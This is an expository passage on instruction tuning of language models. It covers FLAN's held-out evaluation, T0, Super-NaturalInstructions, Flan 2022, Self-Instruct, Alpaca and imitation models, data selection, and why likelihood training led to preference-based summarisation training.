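Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had trained on nothing from the same cluster, so that training on similar datasets would not inflate the results. For the entailment tests, they excluded all seven entailment datasets from training. They also excluded the four paraphrase datasets, because two sentences that mean the same thing entail each other. This left 51 datasets for training.

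Under this rule, the test scores cannot all come from one model. The model tested on entailment was trained on translation, so the translation scores must come from another model, trained on entailment but not on translation. "FLAN" in the results therefore refers to a set of models that share a base model and a training recipe, with a different part of the training data left out for each.

The design depends on good clusters, and Wei and colleagues concede that sorting tasks into them is partly subjective. OpenbookQA and ARC both consist of multiple-choice science questions with four options, so it looks doubtful to put OpenbookQA in the reading comprehension cluster and ARC in the closed-book cluster. The model tested on OpenbookQA had therefore been trained on ARC, and vice versa. FLAN improved a lot on OpenbookQA and on ARC Challenge, the harder part of ARC, and some of that improvement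 may come from training on very similar questions.

Holding out clusters also doesn't keep test questions out of the base model's web training data. To check for this overlap, Wei and colleagues separately scored the test questions that shared no run of roughly 13 words with the training text. These scores were not generally lower than those on the full tests. On RTE, an entailment test, accuracy was 84.1% on all the questions and 84.2% on the two-thirds without overlap. In two of the three rounds of ANLI, a harder entailment test, almost every question overlapped, but the shared text was nearly always in the Wikipedia passage, and the model still had to judge a new statement about it.

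### Results on unseen tasks

The table compares FLAN with its base model and GPT-3. FLAN's scores are averages over up to ten templates, which estimate what a user would get with a typical wording. Scores are percentages, except for translation, which uses BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test | Base model, no examples | Base model, few-shot | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, few-shot | FLAN, no examples |
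|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 3 (entailment) | 39.3 | 40.7 | 34.5 | 40.2 | 47.0 |
| RTE (entailment) | 73.3 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 72.9 | 78.3 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a text) | 81.0 | 80.0 | 60.5 | 77.5 | 80.2 |
| OpenbookQA (science questions) | 41.8 | 50.6 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 77.4 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 42.0 | 49.4 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 61.7 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 3.2 | 22.1 | 14.6 | 29.9 | 18.6 |
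| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 21.9 | 63.3 | 64.3 | 71.2 | 66.5 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 35.5 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 87.7 | 92.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a paragraph's ending) | 57.0 | 58.8 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 56.4 |
| ReCoRD (filling a gap in a news story) | 87.8 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 67.8 |

For each dataset, Wei and colleagues also report FLAN's score with the template that did best on a small separate set of labelled questions. With these templates, FLAN beat GPT-3 without examples on 20 of 25 datasets. FLAN's average score over all templates was higher than GPT-3's on 19, so the result hardly depends on choosing a good wording. They also report that FLAN beat few-shot GPT-3 on 10 datasets. In their tables, that is the count for FLAN's average scores, and the count with the best templates is 12.

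FLAN and GPT-3 differ in their base models as well as their training, so the gap between their scores doesn't reflect instruction tuning alone. With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 by almost 20 points on BoolQ, but FLAN's base model scored slightly higher than FLAN even before instruction tuning. Comparing FLAN with its base model is a better way to measure what instruction tuning added.

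Even this comparison uses different prompts for the two models. LaMDA-PT could not handle FLAN's instructions and scored close to zero with them on most tasks that require writing text. When asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". Wei and colleagues therefore tested it with the prompts Brown and colleagues wrote for GPT-3, which look more like ordinary text. They did not adapt these prompts to LaMDA-PT, so its scores may be somewhat lower than they could have been.

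On some tests, instruction tuning improved scores roughly as much as worked examples did. On translation from French, the base model scored 7.2 without examples and 34.7 with a few, while FLAN scored 35.5 with none. Results on TriviaQA were similar, and on Natural Questions the base model did better with examples than FLAN did without them. The gains are more impressive on ANLI, OpenbookQA and ARC Challenge, where FLAN scored well above the base model even when the base model had examples.

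Entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, had been one of GPT-3's weak points. Wei and colleagues suggest that sentence pairs with such judgments are rare in ordinary text, which makes the task awkward to phrase as text to continue. FLAN's templates phrase the task as a question instead, but the wording could still matter a lot. On CommitmentBank, FLAN averaged 64.1% across templates, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points, and its best template scored 83.9%.

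### Tasks that amount to finishing a sentence

FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of commonsense and coreference (working out who or what a word refers to). It gained 12.7 points on StoryCloze but only 0.6 points on each of the other two. Of the four losses, three were a point or less, but accuracy on ReCoRD fell by 20 points.

Wei and colleagues attribute this to the form of the tasks. HellaSwag gives the start of a paragraph and several possible endings. A base model can choose the ending to which it assigns the highest probability, which is what its original training prepared it to do. Instructions are therefore, in their words, "largely redundant" for such tasks, so training on instructions does not help.

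This accounts well for the scores that barely moved, but it doesn't explain why the ReCoRD score fell so much, since a redundant instruction should do no harm. It also doesn't explain why FLAN improved on StoryCloze, which also asks for the most plausible continuation. The prompt format FLAN had learned may have contributed to the weak results. Listing the answer options lowered FLAN's scores on five of the seven tests, including HellaSwag and ReCoRD, and Wei and colleagues report its results on those five without the options.

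In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation on T0, a similar model. Removing the instructions from the HellaSwag prompts raised T0's median accuracy from 33.65% to 57.93%. On Winogrande, a coreference test, removing them made no substantial difference.

### More clusters, more datasets, more templates

The main hypothesis behind FLAN is that training on more kinds of tasks makes a model better at new ones. To test it, Wei and colleagues held out three clusters of tasks (entailment, closed-book questions and commonsense) and trained models on between one and seven of the others. They started with summarisation alone and added the rest in order of size. The average score on the held-out clusters rose from 49.9% with one training cluster to 63.5% with seven. Only adding the sentiment cluster didn't raise the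 average, which went from 59.3% to 59.2%. Adding the seventh cluster still raised it by 1.6 points, so more clusters might have raised it further.

The experiment can't show which clusters are most useful, because Wei and colleagues added them in only one order. Sentiment might have helped more if it had come first. Adding clusters also raised the number of datasets from 11 to 39, so the gain could come from having more datasets of any kind.

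A second experiment partly separates the effect of adding task clusters from the effect of adding data. With the number of clusters fixed at seven, going from one dataset per cluster to as many as four improved the average by almost 10%. More data of the same kinds therefore also helps, which probably explains some of the gain in the first experiment.

Models fine-tuned with one template per dataset did about as well as models fine-tuned with ten. Wei and colleagues had written ten so that the model would not become tied to one wording. They suggest that very large models may not easily overfit to a single task.

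### Tuning made the smaller models worse

Wei and colleagues repeated the training on models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion weights, and averaged each model's accuracy on 13 held-out tasks. The training substantially improved the two largest models, but the three smaller ones did worse than their untuned versions.

"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" suggests that learning about 40 training tasks uses up all of a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to also learn how to follow instructions. This is only a possible explanation, because the paper did not measure capacity or check whether a small model would do better with fewer tasks. The experiment also used only one family of base models and one set of tasks. It had no model between 8 and 68 billion weights, so it doesn't show at what size instruction tuning starts to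 help rather than hurt.

The finding does not hold for instruction tuning in general, though *Deep Learning for Physicists* still repeats it along with the explanation. Sanh and colleagues report that T0 improved with only 3 billion weights, and small models also gained from Flan 2022, a larger set of tasks presented in Google Research's *The Flan Collection*.

### Training without the instructions

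To test whether the improvement came from the instructions or simply from training on many tasks, Wei and colleagues changed the inputs during training. In one version, the model saw only the input and the answer, such as "The dog runs." and "Le chien court." In another, a tag with the names of the task and dataset came before the input, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". The table shows the average scores on four held-out clusters.

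| Training prompt | Test prompt | Entailment | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Instruction | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Bare input | Instruction | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Tag | Instruction | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Tag | Tag | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

Training with instructions gave the best average by at least 8 points. The bare-input model was at a disadvantage because its training inputs didn't indicate which task they belonged to, and it saw instructions for the first time in the test. The last row is a fairer comparison because the model gets the same kind of prompt in training and in the test, but it still did much worse than FLAN overall.

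Entailment is an exception. The model with tags scored 60.2% and FLAN scored 56.2%. Wei and colleagues attribute this largely to CommitmentBank, which has only 56 test questions. The model with tags scored 83.9% on that dataset, the same as FLAN with its best template, while FLAN averaged 64.1% over all templates. Using FLAN's best score there instead of its average would raise its entailment score to 60.2% as well.

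The experiment shows that the wording of the training prompts matters, but it doesn't show that the model follows the meaning of an instruction in detail. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested this with a T5 model of 770 million weights and the Super-NaturalInstructions collection. They replaced the description of each classification task with a list of its labels, and deleted the descriptions of other tasks. Models trained on these reduced instructions did almost as well on new tasks as models trained on the originals.

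Kung and Peng suggest that much of the gain from instruction tuning comes from learning what an answer should look like. With one training entry per task, the share of the model's classification answers that were valid labels rose from 27% to 97%. Its accuracy rose from about 13% to 43%, roughly the 42.6% expected from picking a valid label at random. With 200 entries per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model also learned something beyond the format.

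But their prompts also contained two worked examples, from which the model could have inferred the task even without a description. And on at least some tests, FLAN's results reflect more than learning the answer format. Guessing among the three valid answers on ANLI gives about 33%, and FLAN averaged between 44% and 48% on its three rounds. The base model scored just under 40%, already better than guessing, so it can't have trailed FLAN because it was unable to produce valid labels.

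### Adding worked examples to the instructions

Instruction tuning and few-shot prompting can also work together. Wei and colleagues gave FLAN prompts with up to 16 solved examples, each with the same instruction but a different input, followed by the instruction with the new input. The examples raised FLAN's average score in every task cluster. They helped most where the answer is long or has an unusual form, as in translation or turning a table of facts into sentences. On Natural Questions, the score rose from 18.6% to 27.2%.

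The examples also made performance depend less on the wording of the instruction. On CommitmentBank, the average rose from 64.1% to 82.6%, and the standard deviation between templates fell from 14.7 points to 4.4. But scores on some datasets fell even though their clusters improved overall. Accuracy on the first round of ANLI fell from 47.7% to 44.2%, and the score on MultiRC, a reading comprehension test, fell from 74.5 to 69.2.

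Wei and colleagues put worked examples in the training prompts as well as the test prompts, so the model had practised learning from examples on other tasks. It saw examples of the held-out tasks only during the test. These results therefore do not show what would happen if a user added examples to a prompt for the original FLAN.

FLAN was also a better starting point than the base model for learning a new task from a few labelled examples. Wei and colleagues used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short sequence of numbers placed before the prompt. With 32 examples from BoolQ, accuracy was 77.5% with FLAN and 55.5% with the base model, even though FLAN had not trained on anything from BoolQ's cluster.

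### Simple requests that FLAN got wrong

FLAN failed to follow some simple instructions despite its good scores on held-out datasets. Wei and colleagues give two examples. When asked for the second word of a sentence, it gave the wrong one. When asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead of answering it. The second mistake seems to come from the training data, in which translation was one of the most common tasks and no dataset asked for an answer in a different language from the question, though two examples are too few to establish this.

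The training data was narrow in other ways too. The instructions were typically one sentence long, and the model could take in only 1,024 tokens, too few for most of the summarisation datasets, so Wei and colleagues did not test summarisation. Most of the datasets came from academic benchmarks with short, definite answers, while OpenAI's customers mainly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming. When Ouyang and colleagues later fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN's data and tested it on those customers' prompts, human judges clearly preferred InstructGPT's answers.

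## Larger task collections and machine-written instructions

In the two years after FLAN, researchers collected more varied templates, many more tasks and longer task descriptions. They then began using language models to write the training data.

### T0 and its volunteer template writers

T0 appeared in October 2021, a month after FLAN. Sanh and colleagues built a tool for writing templates and invited other researchers to contribute. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions wrote 2,073 templates for 177 English datasets, and the collection was named the Public Pool of Prompts (P3). The main rule was that a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task should understand the wording, but contributors were free to be inventive. In one template for spotting duplicate questions, the user is an administrator of the website Quora and asks whether to merge two posts that may be duplicates.

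T0 is an encoder-decoder model with 11 billion weights, in which one part of the network processes the whole input and another generates the answer. It started from Google's T5, which had learned mainly by filling gaps in web text. T5 was then trained to predict the next token on a further 100 billion tokens before Sanh and colleagues tuned it on instructions.

T0's training left out four kinds of task: entailment, coreference, sentence completion, and telling apart the senses of a word. All of T0's scores on these tasks come from one model, whereas FLAN needed a separate model for each held-out cluster. With no examples in the prompt, T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, although GPT-3 is 16 times as large. T0 did better than FLAN on two entailment tests, RTE and CommitmentBank, and worse on ANLI and Winogrande.

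The comparison with GPT-3 is conservative, because T0's scores are medians over all the templates for a dataset, while Brown and colleagues reported results for only one wording per dataset. Sanh and colleagues tried ten wordings with GPT-3 on RTE. The published wording scored 58.8%, and the other nine had a median of 53.0%, which is little better than guessing.

Wei and colleagues had found that ten templates per dataset were no better than one. But for T0, going from one template per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median accuracy on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets and reduced the variation between wordings on 7. Sanh and colleagues suspect that their templates helped because they vary more in length and style than FLAN's. Adding training datasets also raised accuracy but did not reliably make T0 less sensitive to wording.

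Tuning helped a T0 model with 3 billion weights, although it had harmed FLAN's smaller models. Sanh and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, T5's gap-filling training and the variety of their own templates, but they tested neither. Later evidence makes it unlikely that small models need T5's kind of training to benefit from tuning. Kung and Peng fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, a next-token model from Meta, and its accuracy on new classification tasks rose from 4.4% to 59.2%. Much of that gain must come from learning the answer format, since 4.4% is far below what guessing would score, but there is no sign of the harm that Wei and colleagues saw.

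### 1,616 tasks with written definitions

FLAN's task descriptions averaged 8 words. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021) built the Natural Instructions collection from the much longer guidelines given to paid data labellers. Its 61 tasks have descriptions averaging 134 words. The paper came out some months before FLAN, and its authors believe it was the first to show that instructions help a model generalise to new tasks.

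A year later, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to 1,616 tasks in 55 languages. The 88 contributors adapted existing datasets, reused intermediate steps from labelling projects, and made up tasks such as finding the longest palindrome in a string of letters. Each task has a definition, averaging 57 words, and usually a few correct and incorrect answers with explanations. Other contributors reviewed every task, typically over four to six rounds, until they thought an average speaker of the language could do the task from the instructions.

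Wang and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on 757 of the English tasks and called the result Tk-Instruct. They tested it on 119 tasks from other categories. The model had to write out its answers, even for classification, so they needed a score that would work for any kind of text. They used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer, with gaps allowed. If that series has m words, the answer has a words and the reference has r words, then

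ROUGE-L = 100 × 2m / (a + r)

This measures wording, so it can be badly wrong about a single answer. If the reference is "Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania", the wrong answer "Dar es Salaam is the capital of Tanzania" shares five words with it and scores 100 × 10/14, or 71, while the correct answer "Dodoma" scores 100 × 2/7, or 29. Averaged over many tasks, however, the scores had a correlation of 0.998 with human judgements of the models.

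Every model in the table received the definition and two worked examples.

| Model | Weights | ROUGE-L on 119 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer from a worked example | – | 28.5 |
| T5 without instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 fine-tuned on the test tasks themselves | 11 billion | 74.3 |

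Tk-Instruct's lead over InstructGPT is impressive for a model of its size, but Tk-Instruct had been trained on hundreds of tasks in exactly this format, and InstructGPT had not. T0's low score shows how much the format can matter. Kung and Peng found that only 65% of T0's answers to the classification tasks were valid labels. When they restricted its answers to valid labels, its accuracy rose from 34% to 51%.

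The collection is large enough that Wang and colleagues could separate the effect of more tasks from the effect of more data, which Wei and colleagues had only partly done. The score rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training tasks was multiplied by the same factor, and was still rising at 757 tasks. Adding entries beyond 64 per task did not raise it further. More tasks could also make up for a smaller model. A version with 770 million weights trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, almost matching the 48.4 of a version with 3 billion weights trained on 128 tasks.

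They also varied what the prompts contained. A model trained only on definitions scored 45.0 when tested with definitions and 36.4 when tested with two worked examples instead. A model trained only on worked examples scored 49.3 with examples and 22.4 with definitions. A model trained on both together scored 54.3 when given both, and it still did reasonably well when either was missing. Adding incorrect examples barely raised the score, and adding explanations lowered it slightly.

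### Flan 2022 and the mixing of prompt formats

In 2022, researchers at Google merged the datasets behind FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions. They added dialogue, programming tasks and problems with step-by-step solutions, for a total of 1,836 tasks. They used this collection, called Flan 2022, to train Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM. The largest of these models has 540 billion weights.

To find out which changes had helped, Google Research fine-tuned a T5 model with 3 billion weights on the full collection, on versions with one component removed, and on the older collections. The table gives accuracy on two test sets that were not in the training data. MMLU has exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) has 23 tasks that had been difficult for language models.

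| Training data | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, few-shot | BBH, no examples | BBH, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022 | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 39.3 |
| without few-shot prompts | 47.3 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 30.8 |
| without step-by-step solutions | 47.5 | 46.9 | 18.2 | 30.0 |
| without reversed tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 | 18.4 | 24.2 |
| without balancing the sources | 45.4 | 45.8 | 15.1 | 24.3 |
| FLAN (2021) only | 41.4 | 34.8 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
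| T0's collection only | 46.1 | 34.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions only | 35.6 | 31.1 | 10.4 | 15.6 |

Earlier projects had mostly trained models either on bare instructions or on prompts with worked examples, called few-shot prompts. Google Research found that including few-shot prompts in training raised the few-shot score on MMLU by almost 14 points and the score without examples by 3. It had expected a small model trained on both kinds of prompt to do worse at each. In a separate experiment, making just 5% of the training prompts few-shot considerably improved results without examples. The exact proportion hardly mattered, since scores peaked anywhere between 10% and 90%.

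Google Research concludes that mixing the formats helps in every setting, but its table has exceptions. A model trained without few-shot prompts did slightly better on BBH when given no examples, and it scored 38.9 instead of 35.8 on a group of reasoning tests. Mixing gives a large and consistent benefit for few-shot prompting, but its benefit for plain instructions depends on the test.

Removing reversed tasks like FLAN's made no difference to performance on tasks that were in the training data, but it lowered the MMLU score by almost 9 points. Reversed tasks add variety without requiring new data.

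The 3-billion-weight Flan-T5 also did slightly better on MMLU than OPT-IML-Max, an instruction-tuned model with 175 billion weights. Google Research estimates that Flan 2022 includes 94% of the tasks used to tune OPT-IML-Max, and thinks varied templates and mixed formats most likely explain the difference, although the two models also started from different base models. The tests are less independent of the training data than FLAN's were. Flan 2022 includes FLAN's multiple-choice science questions, so the training data already covered MMLU's format and some of its subjects.

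All of these scores come from tasks with reference answers. The Flan 2022 researchers also looked at open-ended requests, and Google Research cites their work as a promising sign that tuning on task collections leads to answers people prefer. Their work leaves open how far developers can get without answers or ratings from people.

### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

A model can do well on a new task without using the instruction if the rest of the prompt shows what to do. To test for this, Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The answer was always "yes" or "no". Some templates contained the right question. Others put an irrelevant remark between the two sentences, such as a tip about making fish stock, or contained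 a question about something else, such as whether the text was sports news. A last group contained only the two sentences.

They fine-tuned T0 and several smaller models on up to 256 labelled examples with each template, and put 16 examples in GPT-3's prompt. On RTE, every model learned about as quickly from irrelevant templates as from proper instructions. Misleading templates slowed some models but made no practical difference to GPT-3. Most models did much worse with no added text, so the wording did have some effect.

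The answer words also affected the models' accuracy more than the question did. With 32 examples, ALBERT, a small model, was 22 points less accurate when it had to answer "no" for entailment and "yes" otherwise. A proper question with arbitrary answer words such as "cat" and "dog" often gave worse results than a misleading question with "yes" and "no".

Without any labelled examples, only the T0 models did much better than guessing. T0++, a version trained on more datasets, scored 78% with the template "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper entailment question. If it had judged the grammar, it would have scored 52.7%, because all the sentences are grammatical. It even scored 72% with a remark about the inflections of Middle English. But T0++ was the only model that did significantly better with proper instructions than with every other kind of template, so training on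 more tasks may have made it somewhat more sensitive to the meaning of instructions.

Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* that people can do well with irrelevant instructions, contrary to what Webson and Pavlick had assumed. They gave each participant one test item and asked for a yes or no. After the remark about Middle English, people gave the right answer for entailment 79% of the time, compared with 83% for T0++ and 75% for GPT-4. Apparently, people also fall back on judging whether one sentence follows from the other when they get two sentences and a yes/no choice with no usable instruction. Good scores with irrelevant prompts are therefore weak evidence against a model.

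Misleading prompts are a better test. Webson and colleagues chose sentences for which the instructed task and the entailment task had opposite answers. People mostly followed the instruction. T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to judge entailment anyway, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 was closer to people but not reliable. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, it gave the entailment answer every time. OpenAI has published too little about GPT-4 for anyone to tell whether its size, its data or its preference training brought it closer to people.

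Besides reducing the definitions in training to lists of labels, Kung and Peng trained models on worked examples with wrong answers. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training entries per task, but with 200, correct examples gave a slight advantage. However, wrong examples in the test prompts lowered scores, mostly on analogy tasks, where the model has to work out the rule from the examples.

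Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, removed parts of the task definitions piece by piece. Scores fell substantially only when they cut descriptions of the output, especially label names. An algorithm that searched for the shortest sufficient definition could delete 60% of the tokens without lowering scores.

Most of this evidence comes from classification, where the labels reveal much of the task. The instruction should matter more when the model has to write something, and one of Kung and Peng's tests supports this. Alpaca, which was trained on a wide range of requests but not on Super-NaturalInstructions, lost only 3.4 points on classification when a list of labels replaced the definition. On tasks that require writing, it lost 9.6 points, falling from 44.4 to 34.8, when Kung and Peng removed the definition entirely.

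### Self-Instruct: tasks written by the model

The task collections lacked open-ended requests, and writing thousands of them by hand is slow. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) used the base GPT-3 model to write them instead. That model follows instructions badly but can continue a pattern, so few-shot prompting could produce the data for instruction tuning.

The process starts with a pool of 175 tasks that the researchers and their colleagues wrote, each with an instruction and one answer. It then repeats four steps:

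1. The software draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and puts them in a prompt. GPT-3 continues the list with new instructions.
2. A second prompt, with 31 solved cases, asks GPT-3 whether each new instruction is a classification task.
3. GPT-3 writes an input, if the task needs one, and then the answer. For classification, the order is reversed: it lists the possible labels first and then writes an input for each. Otherwise it tends to produce inputs with the same label, such as only correct sentences for a task about finding grammatical errors.
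4. A filter discards instructions that are too similar to one in the pool (a ROUGE-L of 70 or more), that mention things like images, or that are too long or too short. The rest join the pool.

This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 answers. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. The instruction, input and answer were all valid in 54% of cases.

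Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its ROUGE-L score from 6.8 to 39.9 on the 119 test tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, with a definition and no worked examples in the prompt. An early InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on answers written by people, scored 40.8. The base model scored 45.0 on the same tasks when the prompt included two worked examples. With a definition alone, it usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when it should, so a large part of the gain from fine-tuning came from getting it to answer at all.

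Wang and colleagues also wrote 252 requests of the kind that users might make, such as drafting emails and writing code. GPT-3 fine-tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions had scored 49.5 on the benchmark tasks, well ahead of the Self-Instruct model, but the Self-Instruct model did much better on the new requests. Its share of answers that were at least acceptable was only 5 percentage points below that of the early InstructGPT. For open-ended use, the kind of data used for training mattered more than how carefully it had been reviewed. However, the people who wrote the requests also graded the answers, and they belonged to the team that had developed the method.

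Adding more data of the same quality brought little improvement beyond about 16,000 instructions. But when a newer InstructGPT model, text-davinci-003, rewrote all the answers, the fine-tuned model did 10% better.

### Alpaca and the limits of imitation

In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford started from the same 175 tasks for *Alpaca*, but had text-davinci-003 write both the new instructions and the answers. This gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA's 7-billion-weight version on them took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100.

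Five of the researchers did a blind comparison of Alpaca's and text-davinci-003's answers to the requests from Self-Instruct. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The result surprised Taori and colleagues, who cautioned that the test was small. They also noticed that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, but the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

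Similar models followed, some with claims that they nearly matched ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims by training their own imitations. They collected ChatGPT's answers from public sources, including about 50,000 conversations users had shared online, and fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens.

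On 255 new prompts, crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, general exam questions and programming, the imitation models were no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. Performance improved with a larger base model but not with more training data.

One pair of answers shows how the raters could have missed this. The question was how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. The imitation's answer had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, and it sounded just as confident. But its explanation was completely wrong, and a rater without specialist knowledge would have had trouble noticing.

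Gudibande and colleagues conclude that this kind of training copies ChatGPT's style much more than its abilities. But when they trained a model on about 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated in the style of one of the tests, its accuracy on that test improved a lot and approached ChatGPT's. Imitation can therefore pass on a narrow ability that the data covers well, but training on a broad sample of conversations did not improve the model's abilities across the board.

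The imitation models were also much better than their base models at staying on task, so copying worked for instruction following in the narrow sense. Gudibande and colleagues recommend copying as a way to avoid the cost of human-written answers if the base model is good enough.

### Combining and selecting data

By 2023, developers could choose among task collections, machine-written instructions and real conversations, and the results with Self-Instruct had shown that the best choice depends on how the model will be used. Yizhong Wang, who was first author on both *Super-NaturalInstructions* and *Self-Instruct*, then compared the open datasets systematically. This led to Tülu, a series of open models trained on a combination of these datasets, as Wang (2025) describes in *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models*.

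Other researchers try to select the most useful examples from a dataset. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, link this to few-shot prompting. They assume that an example is good training data if it also helps as a worked example in a prompt. Their method begins with a measure of how difficult an instruction is for a model:

difficulty = PPL(answer | instruction) / PPL(answer)

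PPL is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is low when the model predicts the text well. If an answer has a perplexity of 20 on its own and 8 after its instruction, the difficulty is 0.4. If adding another example to the prompt lowers the difficulty to 0.3, that example has an influence of 0.1 on this instruction. Han and Huang average each example's influence over a set of related instructions, giving more weight to the less similar ones. They keep the examples with the highest averages and skip any that closely resemble one already chosen.

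They tested the method on two machine-written datasets, Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM. Alpaca-GPT4 follows the Self-Instruct approach with better answers, while WizardLM uses a model to rewrite simple requests into harder ones with several steps. Models trained on the selected 10% beat models trained on all the data. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, their wins exceeded their losses by 17% to 31% of the test prompts, depending on the model and dataset. On ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 59.0% when trained on a tenth of Alpaca-GPT4 and 53.0% when trained on all of it.

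In Alpaca-GPT4, the 10% of examples that a model finds hardest and the 10% that are most influential had only about a tenth of their examples in common, which is what chance would produce. Yet an existing method that selects by difficulty did nearly as well as selecting by influence in the four comparisons, and slightly better in one. The main results don't include a model trained on a random 10%, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from careful selection and how much from training on less of this data.

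However, training on less data lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.4% after training on all of the WizardLM data and 52.8% after training on the selected tenth. Mistral-7B, another small open model, also lost about 3 points.

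## The limits of training on example answers

Instruction tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers. Before FLAN appeared, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that training a model to make human-written text probable is not the same as training it to write well. They trained models on people's preferences instead.

### Three problems with likelihood

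The loss does not distinguish serious errors from harmless ones. Suppose a person summarises a post as "My boss refused to pay me", and two models both give "refused" a probability of 0.3. The first model puts most of the remaining 0.7 on "declined", and the second puts most of it on "agreed". Both have a loss of 1.20 for that token, but the second would usually state the opposite of what happened. A model that matched its training data perfectly would avoid the false word, but real models have limited capacity, and the loss does not prioritise getting facts right over choosing the same synonym as the example.

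Likelihood also rewards a model for imitating poor demonstrations. If a fifth of the demonstrations are poor, a perfect imitator gives poor answers a fifth of the time, and the loss penalises it for doing better. In a simplified case with one good answer and one poor one, the average loss is

−(0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q))

where q is the model's probability of giving the good answer. This is lowest at q = 0.8, where it is 0.50. A model that gave the good answer 95% of the time would have a loss of 0.64. In this simple case, a developer could avoid the problem by always taking the most probable answer. Stiennon and colleagues did something similar in their final evaluations, where every model wrote the most probable token at each step. This doesn't help with faults that most of the demonstrations share.

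The third problem is that the model trains on the true preceding tokens, but when it writes an answer, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. If each token has a 1% chance of being a mistake unlike anything in the demonstrations, a 48-token summary has a 38% chance of containing at least one, and a 500-token answer has a 99% chance. After such a mistake, the model is continuing a kind of text it was never trained on. Stiennon and colleagues therefore expected preference training to matter most for long answers.

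### Summaries trained on preferences

They tested their method on Reddit posts whose authors had added a short summary. From about 3 million posts, they kept 123,169 with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, a narrow range that limits the effect of length on quality. They first fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on these summaries. Contractors then made 64,832 comparisons, each time choosing the better of two summaries, most of which were written by models. They trained a reward model to predict these choices, then used reinforcement learning to train the summariser to score highly on it, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model.

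People preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to the Reddit authors' summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times as large only 43% of the time. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion weights did even better than the smaller one. Contractors gave 45% of its summaries the top score of 7, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit authors' summaries. The larger feedback-trained model improved most at covering the post's important information.

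Part of this advantage came from length, because the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts people's choices from which system wrote each summary and the lengths of the two summaries, then set the lengths equal. This lowered the rate at which people preferred the larger model's summaries to the authors' by about 5 points, to about 65%. Length explained about a third of the larger model's lead over the supervised model.

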